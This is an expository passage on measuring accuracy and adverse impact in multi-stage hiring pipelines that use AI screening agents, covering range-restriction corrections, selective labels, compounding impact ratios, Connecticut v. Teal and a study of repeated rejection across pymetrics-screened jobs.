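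Interrater reliability is the variance in ratings due to real differences between applicants, divided by the total variance. Suppose those differences contribute 0.6 and disagreement between raters contributes 0.4. If a perfect earlier screen keeps the best 20%, the first part shrinks to about 0.13, the second stays at 0.4, and reliability falls from 0.60 to 0.25. The raters are as careful as before, but the people in front of them are more alike. (Average gaps between groups can shrink among survivors for a similar reason.)

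An auditor who finds that an interview agent and a recruiter disagree about most finalists shouldn't infer that either judges applicants badly in general. But the low agreement rate is accurate for the choice among those finalists. If two competent raters can't agree on them, the final ranking is partly luck, and the employer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between third and fourth place.

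### The dispute over how much to correct

Personnel psychologists long corrected for range restriction routinely. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued that the field had been overcorrecting, and their 2023 article explains the argument to practitioners. Their argument concerns meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same kind of test. In a predictive study, researchers typically test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job.

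Only predictive studies normally record the spread of scores among applicants. Meta-analysts therefore took the average ratio of spreads from those studies and applied it to the rest. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and Sackett and colleagues argue that employers in those studies had usually hired on some other basis, so the spread of test scores had narrowed much less.

In the worked example, the second score had a true validity of 0.50 but appeared to have a validity of 0.41 among survivors. Correcting it with Case 2, using the ratio of spreads for the *first* score, would overcorrect it to 0.69.

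The new estimates were lower for most methods, partly because of newer data but largely because Sackett and colleagues left out corrections they considered unfounded.

| Screening method | Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate | Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
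| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

This changes which stages look worth having. Many selection systems had been built around cognitive ability tests, even though these tests had the largest average score difference between Black and White test-takers of any method in the review. Removing the ability test from a combination of six methods lowers validity from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new figures, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old ones. Woods and Patterson (2024) likewise conclude that the evidence doesn't justify weighting such tests as heavily as employers have.

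The critics disputed the premise that concurrent studies involve little range restriction. Sackett's group had argued that restriction would be small unless the employer had hired very selectively on something highly correlated with the test. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that correlations as high as 0.90 between the basis for hiring and the later test are not implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, added that employers often run concurrent studies on tests they already use for hiring. They also objected to the preference for cautious estimates, arguing that a deliberately low estimate is still biased.

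Much of the argument depended on one dataset, from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The psychologist John Hunter had estimated in 1983 that employees' scores were only 0.67 times as spread out as applicants' scores, which implies a large correction. Ones and Viswesvaran defended that figure because it came from standard deviations reported for each sample. Sackett, Berry and colleagues responded in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023) with a similar analysis of newer studies covering about 38,000 people. They estimated that the spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees, compared with 50% in Hunter's analysis.

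The two sides disagreed about what a 1984 meta-analysis had shown. Oh, Mendoza and Le cited it as evidence that predictive and concurrent studies give similar validities. Sackett and colleagues cited the rest of the finding, in which ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that didn't use the test for hiring, and 0.26 in those that did. One would expect this order if using a test for hiring lowers its measured validity, although the differences are small and the studies may have differed in other ways.

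Later data have mostly supported lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Even a Case 2 correction using Hunter's ratio and a reliability of 0.60 would raise 0.16 to only about 0.30, so the choice of correction can't bring the estimate for recent jobs back to the old 0.51. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that an early version of this dataset favoured studies designed to promote newer tests, but Sackett and colleagues compared studies by purpose and found no difference in validity.

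In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods. They found that applicants for a given occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. Degree requirements act as an earlier pipeline stage that the employer doesn't run, so applicants already vary less in ability when they take the employer's test. When employees are compared with actual applicants instead of the whole workforce, there is little range restriction to correct in about 75% of cases.

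The argument continued in 2025, and no study appears to have settled it in 2026. Fine (2025) compared the validity of one assessment among employees and applicants at two large financial institutions, with nearly 3,000 people in each comparison and no range restriction in the applicant groups, and found no significant difference. This supports the use of concurrent studies, but it covers only one assessment in one industry. In September 2025, several of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025). A handbook-style chapter by Kuncel, Bazian and Hazboun covers new research both for and against the view that psychologists had overestimated validity.

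Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome rather than from range restriction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army project in which ability had a corrected validity of 0.15 for a factor based on supervisors' and peers' ratings and 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency. That difference is larger than the effect of any correction in this dispute.

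Sackett and colleagues seem right that nobody should borrow a correction from a setting where selection worked differently. But leaving out the correction assumes that selection hasn't changed the spread of scores, which is a risky default for a chain of AI agents. Their reassurance about leaving it out depends on the earlier basis for selection and the score under audit correlating well below 0.70. They make an exception for an employer that replaces one vendor's test with a similar one, and two language models reading the same résumé look much like that case.

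The evaluator of an automated chain can often avoid the guesswork. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the reply to Oh, Le and Roth, endorses correction when the necessary information is available. It also suggests giving the test to a sample of applicants, without using their scores, to measure the spread. With an AI agent that reads résumés, this requires little more than running it on people the first agent rejected.

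### People with no outcome at all

Corrections for range restriction adjust one correlation, but an employer cannot use them to identify which rejected applicants would have done well. If the employer in the running example hires everyone who passes three agents with independent errors, it will see from its records that 87% of hires do well. It cannot learn from those records that the chain rejected 54 qualified people, because the records would be the same if the chain had rejected 400.

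Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from or is tested against, and past decisions determine who has one. Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in multi-stage selection in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*. The employer learns more about each person at every stage, so it knows least about those it rejected first. A model trained on past hires may meet a fairness constraint in training and still be quite unfair to future applicants, who are more varied than those hires.

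Retraining on new hires doesn't fix this. If a résumé agent wrongly rejects people with career breaks, none of them will be hired, so the new data can't show that they would have done well. Using the next stage's approvals as labels gives more data but leaves the same gap, since the next agent evaluates only the people forwarded to it. These labels also record that agent's assessment rather than job performance.

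One remedy, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to hires who resemble the people usually rejected. Each hire's weight is 1 divided by the chance of being selected. Suppose the employer hires 200 of 400 applicants with a degree, and 160 of them do well. It hires only 60 of 600 without one, and 30 do well. Among all hires, 73% do well. Each hire with a degree counts as two applicants and each hire without one counts as ten, so the weighted estimate is that 620 of the 1,000 applicants, or 62%, would do well if hired.

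Jia and colleagues extend the method to several stages, and it needs two assumptions at each:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among people with the same recorded information, those selected and those rejected would have done equally well. This fails if a recruiter noticed something relevant and didn't write it down.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of applicant had some chance of being selected. If the employer had hired nobody without a degree, there would be no one to give the extra weight to.

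In experiments on data adapted from a public research repository, their selection rules raised precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) by 11.6% over the existing policy and reduced their measure of unfairness by 38%.

Human and automated screens tend to violate different assumptions. Recruiters are inconsistent, so most kinds of applicant have some chance of passing, but recruiters act on impressions that aren't recorded. An agent's score is recorded, so an evaluator can know exactly what the decision depended on. But with a fixed pass mark, everyone below it has no chance of passing, so positivity fails by design. If the agent's scores vary slightly between runs, some applicants near the pass mark could have passed or failed, and comparisons there are informative, though not about applicants far below it.

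Another approach, which Jia and colleagues credit to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), uses differences in strictness between decision-makers. When a lenient recruiter hires people whom a strict one would have rejected, the performance of those hires is evidence about the strict recruiter's rejections. This works best if applicants reach recruiters roughly at random. An employer that replaces twenty recruiters with one agent and one pass mark loses this source of evidence.

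The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 that allows for unrecorded influences on selection. It has two steps. The analyst first models each applicant's chance of being selected, then predicts performance among those selected with an added term:

expected performance = *a* + *bx* + *ρσλ*

Here *x* is the recorded information, *a* and *b* are the constant and slope to be estimated, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the part of performance that *x* doesn't predict. *λ* is larger for people who were less likely to be selected. It is 1.40 for someone who had a 20% chance and 0.35 for someone who had an 80% chance. Someone hired despite a low chance probably had an advantage that *x* doesn't record, and *ρ* is the correlation between such advantages and the part of performance that *x* doesn't predict.

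Heckman's method assumes that the model of selection is right and that the unrecorded influences on selection and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affected people's chance of selection but not how well they would work. The number of vacancies in the week they applied might qualify, unless better people apply when more jobs are open. Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

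When an agent uses a fixed pass mark, the evaluator knows why each person was rejected, and the main difficulty is that there are no outcomes for people who scored below the mark. Heckman's correction doesn't address this. A statistical model can fill the gap only by assuming that the pattern above the pass mark continues below it. Advancing a few rejected applicants at random, as Schonemann and Heene suggested for university admissions, would supply real outcomes.

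## Calculating group gaps at each stage and overall

Group gaps are easier to measure than accuracy, because the evaluator needs to know only who advanced at each stage and which group each person belongs to. Nobody has to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed. The pass rates of a chain multiply for any set of applicants, so they multiply within each group. Dividing one group's product by the other's gives the impact ratio for the whole pipeline:

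overall impact ratio = (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × (a₃/b₃)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are one group's pass rates at the three stages, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the comparison group's. Each rate covers only the people who reached that stage.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each of three stages passes 50% of the men who reach it and 42.5% of the women. Every stage has an impact ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 125 men and about 77 women pass all three stages, so the overall ratio is about 0.61. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, three stages with equal ratios would each need about 0.93 (the cube root of 0.8), and four would each need about 0.95.

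Significance tests on single stages can also fail to detect a gap, because the pool shrinks from stage to stage. Only 250 men and 181 women reach the third stage, and the gap there could easily be due to chance (z = 1.5, where the usual threshold is 1.96). For the whole pipeline, z is 3.6, well above that threshold.

### Ratios from separate tests

The multiplication doesn't work with ratios measured by testing each agent separately on all applicants. Suppose an agent passes 50% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.8. If an employer runs it twice and gets the same results, the second run removes nobody else, so the ratio stays at 0.8 instead of falling to 0.64.

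Two different agents with those pass rates could produce almost any ratio of women's to men's overall pass rates. If they agree completely about men but decide independently about women, 50% of men and 16% of women pass both, a ratio of 0.32. If they agree completely about women but decide independently about men, 40% of women and 25% of men pass both, and the gap reverses.

Agents that show no group gap when tested separately can still create one together. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two groups with the same average chance of acceptance. Everyone in the uniform group has a 75% chance, while in the mixed group half the people are certain to pass and half have a 50% chance. In the paper's example, people need only one acceptance out of two, as with college applications, and the uniform group does better. In a chain, where an applicant needs every acceptance,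 the mixed group does better. After three independent decisions, 56% of the mixed group and 42% of the uniform group remain, so the impact ratio is 0.75, although each agent tested alone would have a ratio of 1.

### Why a later stage can look fair

How much a difference in average scores affects the impact ratio depends on how strict the stage is. If scores follow a bell curve, areas under the curve give the ratio directly (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009, *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact tradeoff*). When a stage passes half of the higher-scoring group, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations is enough to break the four-fifths rule, according to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, an outline of a 1994 review by Sackett and Wilk. When it passes only 10% of that group, a gap of about 0.12 is enough.

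If two groups' average scores differ by 0.5 standard deviations and a cutoff passes 20% of the higher-scoring group, about 9% of the lower-scoring group passes, an impact ratio of 0.45. Among those who pass, the gap between the groups' averages is only about 0.1 of the original standard deviation (or about 0.2 of the standard deviation among those who pass, since their scores are less spread out). The gap shrinks because everyone who passes has scored above the same cutoff, and most people in both groups scored only slightly above it.

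Suppose a second stage uses the same score and raises the cutoff so that half of the higher group's remaining applicants pass. Then 42% of the lower group's remaining applicants pass, a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer had applied that cutoff to all applicants at the start, the ratio would have been 0.37.

A different second score shows a smaller version of the same effect. The few survivors from the lower group are further above their own group's average (1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the higher group), so they also tend to be further above it on anything that correlates with the first score. If *r* is that correlation within each group, and all gaps are in the original standard deviations:

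second-score gap among survivors = second-score gap among applicants − *r* × (first-score gap among applicants − first-score gap among survivors)

With a gap of 0.5 on both scores and *r* = 0.5, the gap on the second score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the scores are unrelated, it doesn't fall.

Some studies have given a test only to people who had already passed an earlier one. Using simulated applicants, Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2001) found in *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences* that such studies underestimate the ethnic gap on the second test. The estimates were 30–70% too low when the first screen was strict and had a large ethnic gap of its own, and the two scores correlated above 0.30. A vendor who measures an interview agent's group gap on employers' shortlists has the same problem. The figure will probably be too low for an employer who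 plans to interview everyone.

De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, calculated the effect over a whole pipeline. They used exact formulas instead of simulation, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. In their main example, 70% of applicants are White, 20% Black and 10% Asian. The first stage keeps the top 60% on biodata, a scored record of a person's background and experience. The second keeps half of those, based on a mix of cognitive ability and conscientiousness, and the third hires one in three of those remaining, based on a structured interview. The group gaps and correlations come from earlier meta-analyses. The table compares Black with White applicants, with gaps in standard deviations.

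| Stage | Score gap, all applicants | Score gap, people who reach the stage | Impact ratio at the stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodata | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Ability and conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.432 | 0.344 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.930 | 0.320 |

The interview gap was small partly because of the earlier screening. If the employer had interviewed all applicants first and still passed one in three, the interview's ratio would have been about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor with only the stage ratios would miss this and call the interview the fairest stage.

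A gap can also change direction. White applicants initially scored 0.09 higher on conscientiousness, but among those who passed the first two stages, Black applicants scored 0.28 higher. The second stage let conscientiousness make up for a lower ability score, so Black applicants who passed it had often needed a higher conscientiousness score.

The same example shows why the comparison group has to stay the same across stages. Under the four-fifths rule, each group is compared with the group that has the highest pass rate. At the second stage that was Asian applicants, who passed at 1.137 times the White rate, so their ratio for that stage is 1. Their ratios for the three stages are then 0.859, 1 and 0.854, which multiply to 0.73. But White applicants had the highest rate overall, and the Asian ratio measured against them throughout was 0.834. An auditor who multiplied the published ratios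 would wrongly report adverse impact, because 0.73 is below the rule's threshold of 0.8 and the actual overall ratio is above it.

The order of the stages matters as well. De Corte and colleagues compared an ability test and an interview that predict task performance equally well but have Black–White gaps of 1.00 and 0.23. Each stage passed 45% of the people who reached it. Putting the ability test first gave an overall ratio of 0.31, and putting the interview first gave 0.27, with hires of almost the same quality. It was also much cheaper to start with the test, at about $80,000 per 1,000 applicants compared with $116,000. Screening first on the score with the large gap does more to shrink the gap on the other one. The advantage disappeared when the two scores were uncorrelated, and it didn't hold when the employer applied the ability test more strictly than the interview. (An earlier simulation,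 *Multi-stage selection strategies*, compared 14 ways of using two predictors and also found that the choice made a marked difference.)

### When fair stages make a fair chain

Equal opportunity, a common alternative to the impact ratio, compares pass rates among qualified people only. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out how departures from it combine over two stages. If qualified minority applicants pass the first stage at 1 + *ε* times the majority rate and the second at 1 + *δ* times, they pass the whole pipeline at (1 + *ε*)(1 + *δ*) times the majority rate. The proof applies the product rule to qualified people, and it needs three assumptions:

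- Nobody gets the job without passing the first stage.
- The second-stage rates cover qualified people who passed the first stage.
- The first-stage rates cover everyone qualified for the *job*, whether or not they meet the first stage's own standard.

In one illustration, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. Tripling the minority's relative chance at just one stage, either interviewing or hiring, gives an expected 1.5 majority hires and 0.5 minority hires. If the employer triples that chance at one stage and cuts it to a third at the other, the expected hires are 1.8 and 0.2, the same as with no adjustment. But a later stage can make up for an earlier one only if enough minority applicants reach it.

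The assumption about first-stage rates is the one most likely to fail, as Bower and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may be able to do the job but have a poor résumé because nobody taught them to write one. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people who could do the job, and 80 in the first group have strong résumés but only 50 in the second do. A résumé agent passes 90% of the people with strong résumés in each group and nobody else. It treats the groups identically when résumés are equally strong, but it passes 72 capable people from the first group and 45 from the second, a ratio of 0.63. An interview stage that passed both groups at the same rate would leave that ratio unchanged.

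Recommendation systems, including those that show people job adverts, have a similar weakness. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which a retrieval step cuts millions of items to a few hundred or thousand before other models score them. Engineers often tune retrieval for a single outcome, such as clicks, which may suit one group's preferences better than another's. The scoring models can then be accurate for everyone, but some users still get poor recommendations because retrieval has already removed the items they would prefer. In hiring, this could create a gap between groups before anyone applies, which a calculation that starts with the applicants would miss.

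Another approach compares individuals instead of groups. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants have similar chances. Someone first decides how different each pair of applicants is for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their chances may then differ by no more than that number. (Agreeing on those numbers is the hard part, and the formal results take them as given.)

Dwork and Ilvento showed that a pipeline can break this limit even when every stage obeys it. If two applicants differ by 0.4, a stage may give one a 0.9 chance of passing and the other 0.5. After two such independent stages, their chances are 0.81 and 0.25, a difference of 0.56. With the same chances at every stage, the difference stays above 0.4 for pipelines of two to eight stages. For two identical stages, the overall difference is the single-stage difference multiplied by the sum of the two applicants'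 chances at one stage, so the gap widens whenever that sum is more than 1.

In a strict pipeline, measuring the gap between groups as a difference usually leads to a different conclusion than measuring it as a ratio. If two groups' chances of getting through are 0.3 and 0.1 after one stage, and 0.09 and 0.01 after two, the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.08, which suggests that the pipeline is getting fairer. But the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.11, which suggests the opposite. For a job that few people get, the ratio seems the better guide, since small chances can't differ by much.

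When each stage judges people independently, the unfairness at least builds up gradually. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that it can become as large as possible in just two stages if the second stage's treatment of a person depends on who else got through. Their counterexample, with numbers added, goes like this:

1. An employer has 100 equally qualified applicants, in ten fixed batches of ten.
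2. The first stage picks one batch at random. Every applicant has a 10% chance, so the stage is perfectly fair.
3. The second stage hires everyone if the batch is number 7 and nobody otherwise. It never treats two people in the same batch differently, so it is also fair to everyone it compares.
4. People in batch 7 have a 10% chance of a job, and the other 90 applicants have none.

The result is the same however the employer draws up the batches, even if it does so by race. An audit of the first stage would find equal chances, and an audit of the second stage that compared people within the batch would find equal treatment.

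Many stages rank people against one another, so a person's chances depend on who else is in their group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a company that hires talented minority employees onto the same team so they can support each other, and spreads talented majority employees across other teams. If the company then promotes the best person on each team, the talented minority employees compete with one another and fewer of them are promoted. In another of their examples, two people have identical qualifications, but one has a 35% chance of promotion and the other has a 57% chance, because the first has an equally strong teammate.

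An agent that forwards the top three from each day's applications could treat people just as unevenly. An evaluator can test for this by placing the same application in several batches and comparing the results. Scoring each person against a fixed standard removes the dependence on the batch. Dwork and colleagues show that when a stage has to rank people, it helps if the earlier stage gives similar people similar chances of facing each kind of competition.

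### When scores are noisier for one group

A gap can appear even if two groups are equally good on average and the screen is biased against neither. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a screen whose score is true quality plus random error, with more error for one group. The error might be larger because a recruiter has less experience with foreign degrees, or an algorithm has less data on them. It spreads that group's scores out, so more of its members score very high or very low. As a result, the screen selects too few people from the group it measures more accurately if it passes fewer than half of all applicants, and too few from the other group if it passes more than half.

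Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 in the noisier group and 0.5 in the other. If the groups are the same size and the screen passes the top 20%, about 23% of the noisier group and 17% of the other group pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76. If the screen passes only the top 5%, the ratio falls to 0.44.

The extra people selected from the noisier group mostly had lucky scores. Those selected from that group average 0.94 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.32 for the other group. Requiring equal selection rates would therefore raise the average quality of those selected, here from 1.10 to 1.12. Emelianov and colleagues proved that equal rates always help in a single stage of this kind. If a second stage reveals true quality, equal rates at the first stage help when that stage passes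 either very many people or only slightly more than the employer will finally select, but they can do some harm in between.

However, the direction of the gap depends on how the screen handles uncertainty. The model assumes that the screen uses raw scores, errors included. A well-trained predictor instead pulls uncertain cases towards the average, which narrows the spread of the noisier group's scores. In the example, the pass rates would then swap, to 17% for the noisier group and 23% for the other, and requiring equal rates would slightly lower quality. It isn't obvious which pattern a language model's résumé scores follow, so an evaluator should compare the spread of scores in each group as well as the averages.

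Unequal noise at one stage also affects the next stage's pass rates. Suppose the first stage uses raw scores, as in the original example, and the second measures true quality perfectly, passing everyone at least one standard deviation above the mean. The second stage passes about 46% of the noisier group's survivors and 69% of the other group's, an impact ratio of 0.67 against the noisier group. Both stages now fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, even though the second makes no errors. The ratio over the whole pipeline is 0.88.

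## Choosing what to count: stage, job, employer or final result

A gap at one stage may not show up in the final figures, and a gap in one job may not show up in the figures for a whole employer or vendor. Before calculating an impact ratio, an evaluator therefore has to decide which decisions and applicants it should cover, a choice that has determined the outcome of a lawsuit in the United States.

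### A test with a gap and a final result without one

The US Supreme Court decided *Connecticut v. Teal* by five votes to four in 1982. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test before it considered anything else about them.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
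| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a label the state disputed. The state argued that it had a complete defence because the final result, or "bottom line", favoured Black candidates.

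The employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971, the Supreme Court had read it to cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another and the employer can't justify it. The majority in *Teal* rejected the state's defence because Title VII protects individuals. A person shut out by an unjustified test has lost the chance to compete, and promoting someone else of the same race doesn't restore it. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

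Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that the employees were using group figures to prove their case while denying the state the same kind of evidence. He argued that if disparate impact means harm to a group, there is none when the process as a whole hasn't harmed the group. He also warned that employers might drop tests or hire by quota.

In a footnote to the dissent, Powell pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by folding the test score into one overall decision. The test would then no longer be a separate barrier, and only the final decisions would count. This is the difference between hurdles and compensatory scoring. In AI screening, three agents that can each reject an applicant create three barriers to examine, while one language model that weighs the same evidence and gives a single score creates one. An employer could merge its stages just to reduce the number of barriers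 examined, without making the screening fairer.

In the final result in *Teal*, white candidates were promoted at only 0.59 times the Black rate, which fails the four-fifths rule in the other direction. That difference could plausibly be due to chance (z = 1.7), but the difference in test pass rates was much less likely to be (z = 3.8). The majority and the dissent were addressing different questions, and an evaluator with the same records can answer both.

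### What the Uniform Guidelines do with the bottom line

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule and set out how employers can show that a selection procedure is valid. The Guidelines start with the final result. If the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) directs the employer to evaluate the individual components. If the total process has none, the agencies usually won't take action over a single component.

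Connecticut relied on that second provision, but the Supreme Court treated it as a statement of the agencies' enforcement priorities. The Court noted that the agencies had written in 1979 that the bottom line was "not a rule of law". A rejected applicant could therefore sue over a stage that the agencies would not have challenged.

Checking the overall result first catches small gaps that add up over several stages. But when reviewers then check each component, they may find that every one satisfies the four-fifths rule on its own.

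That is a problem for plaintiffs because, since 1991, Title VII has explicitly required them to show that "a particular employment practice" causes the disparate impact. As an exception, they can treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This exception will probably be least useful against a chain of agents that logs every score, because its stages are easy to separate.

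Even with complete records, it may be unclear which stage caused a gap. Paetzold and Willborn, in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, use the term "concurrence" for the problems that arise when an employer screens people with two or more practices. Suppose two agents each pass the same 50% of men and the same 40% of women. Removing either agent leaves the overall impact ratio at 0.8, because the other still rejects the same people. If "cause" means that the gap would shrink without the practice, neither agent causes it alone, although the two together do. An evaluator should therefore test removing both agents together, as well as each one separately.

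### How combining jobs can hide a gap or create one

A vendor whose agent screens for many jobs has to decide whether to combine them in one calculation. Combining them gives a larger sample, but it can hide a real disparity or show a false one.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for each of two jobs. An agent passes 60% of the men and 40% of the women for the first job, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the ratio for the two jobs combined is 1.

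Now suppose the agent treats men and women identically, passing 80% of applicants for an easy job and 20% for a hard one. If 900 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women apply for the easy job, and the rest apply for the hard one, 74% of the men and 50% of the women pass overall. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is therefore 0.68 across both jobs, though the rates are equal within each job.

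The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from people picked at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because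 employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to return to the ones that weren't recommended.

With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Researchers from pymetrics had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier analysis.

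Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
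| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions received far more than their share of applications. One reason may be that gaps are easier to detect in jobs with many applicants. If an agent passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, the difference becomes statistically significant only with about 190 applicants in each group. A job with fewer applicants could have the same gap and appear in the study as having no adverse impact.

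Testing hundreds of positions also produces some false alarms. To account for this, the counts in the table use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that limits the expected share of findings that are false. Without it, 17.6% of the positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate one employer.

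Grouping positions by occupation again hid most of the problem. The average impact ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across only eight positions. Dividing applicants into narrower groups revealed more of the problem. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, while women as a whole sent 0.6% of theirs to positions with adverse impact on women.

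The games contained no explicit information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group gaps from every model it built. The gaps may have remained because the applicants for a job differed from the people on whom pymetrics tested the model, but the study didn't establish the cause.

The results justify calculating ratios for each job first. For jobs that are too small to analyse alone, an evaluator can add up shortfalls instead of combining pass rates. A job's shortfall is the number of women expected to pass, which is the number who applied multiplied by the job's overall pass rate, minus the number who did pass. The total isn't distorted by men and women applying for different jobs, but opposite gaps can still cancel out, so evaluators should report it alongside the individual ratios.

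### People whom every employer rejects

Impact ratios compare groups, so they can't show whether the same individuals keep being rejected. If five employers use the same vendor, someone who applies to all five may get judgments that are much less independent than they look.

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is not recommended for any position they applied to. Some of this would happen by chance, so the study compares the observed rate with a baseline that assumes independent decisions. Suppose someone applies to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants. The baseline chance that all three reject the person would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Averaging this figure over everyone who applied to three positions gives the baseline for three applications.

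The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, about 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have received none. The study's baseline differs somewhat from this rough figure because it uses each position's actual rejection rate. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation.

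Shared models and shared data are part of the explanation. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, though few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. More often, different models used the same evidence. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any application in that period. Someone who played badly because of a poor connection would carry that result into every application during that time, even if each employer used a different model.

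For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which ones received a callback. Some of those companies may have used algorithms, but probably not all from one vendor. The companies all ignored the same applicant about as often as they would have if each had decided independently, and the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.69).

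Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejection may therefore come from having one vendor assess everyone. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in how well they suit the work. Independent recruiters would still tend to reject the same weak applicants, so real decisions should be correlated even without a shared vendor. The experiment also rarely sent an identical résumé to several companies, so the reanalysis had to treat résumés as the same person if they shared a name and certain other characteristics.

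A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that use one vendor and employers that use several. Without that comparison, the data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of that clustering is error.

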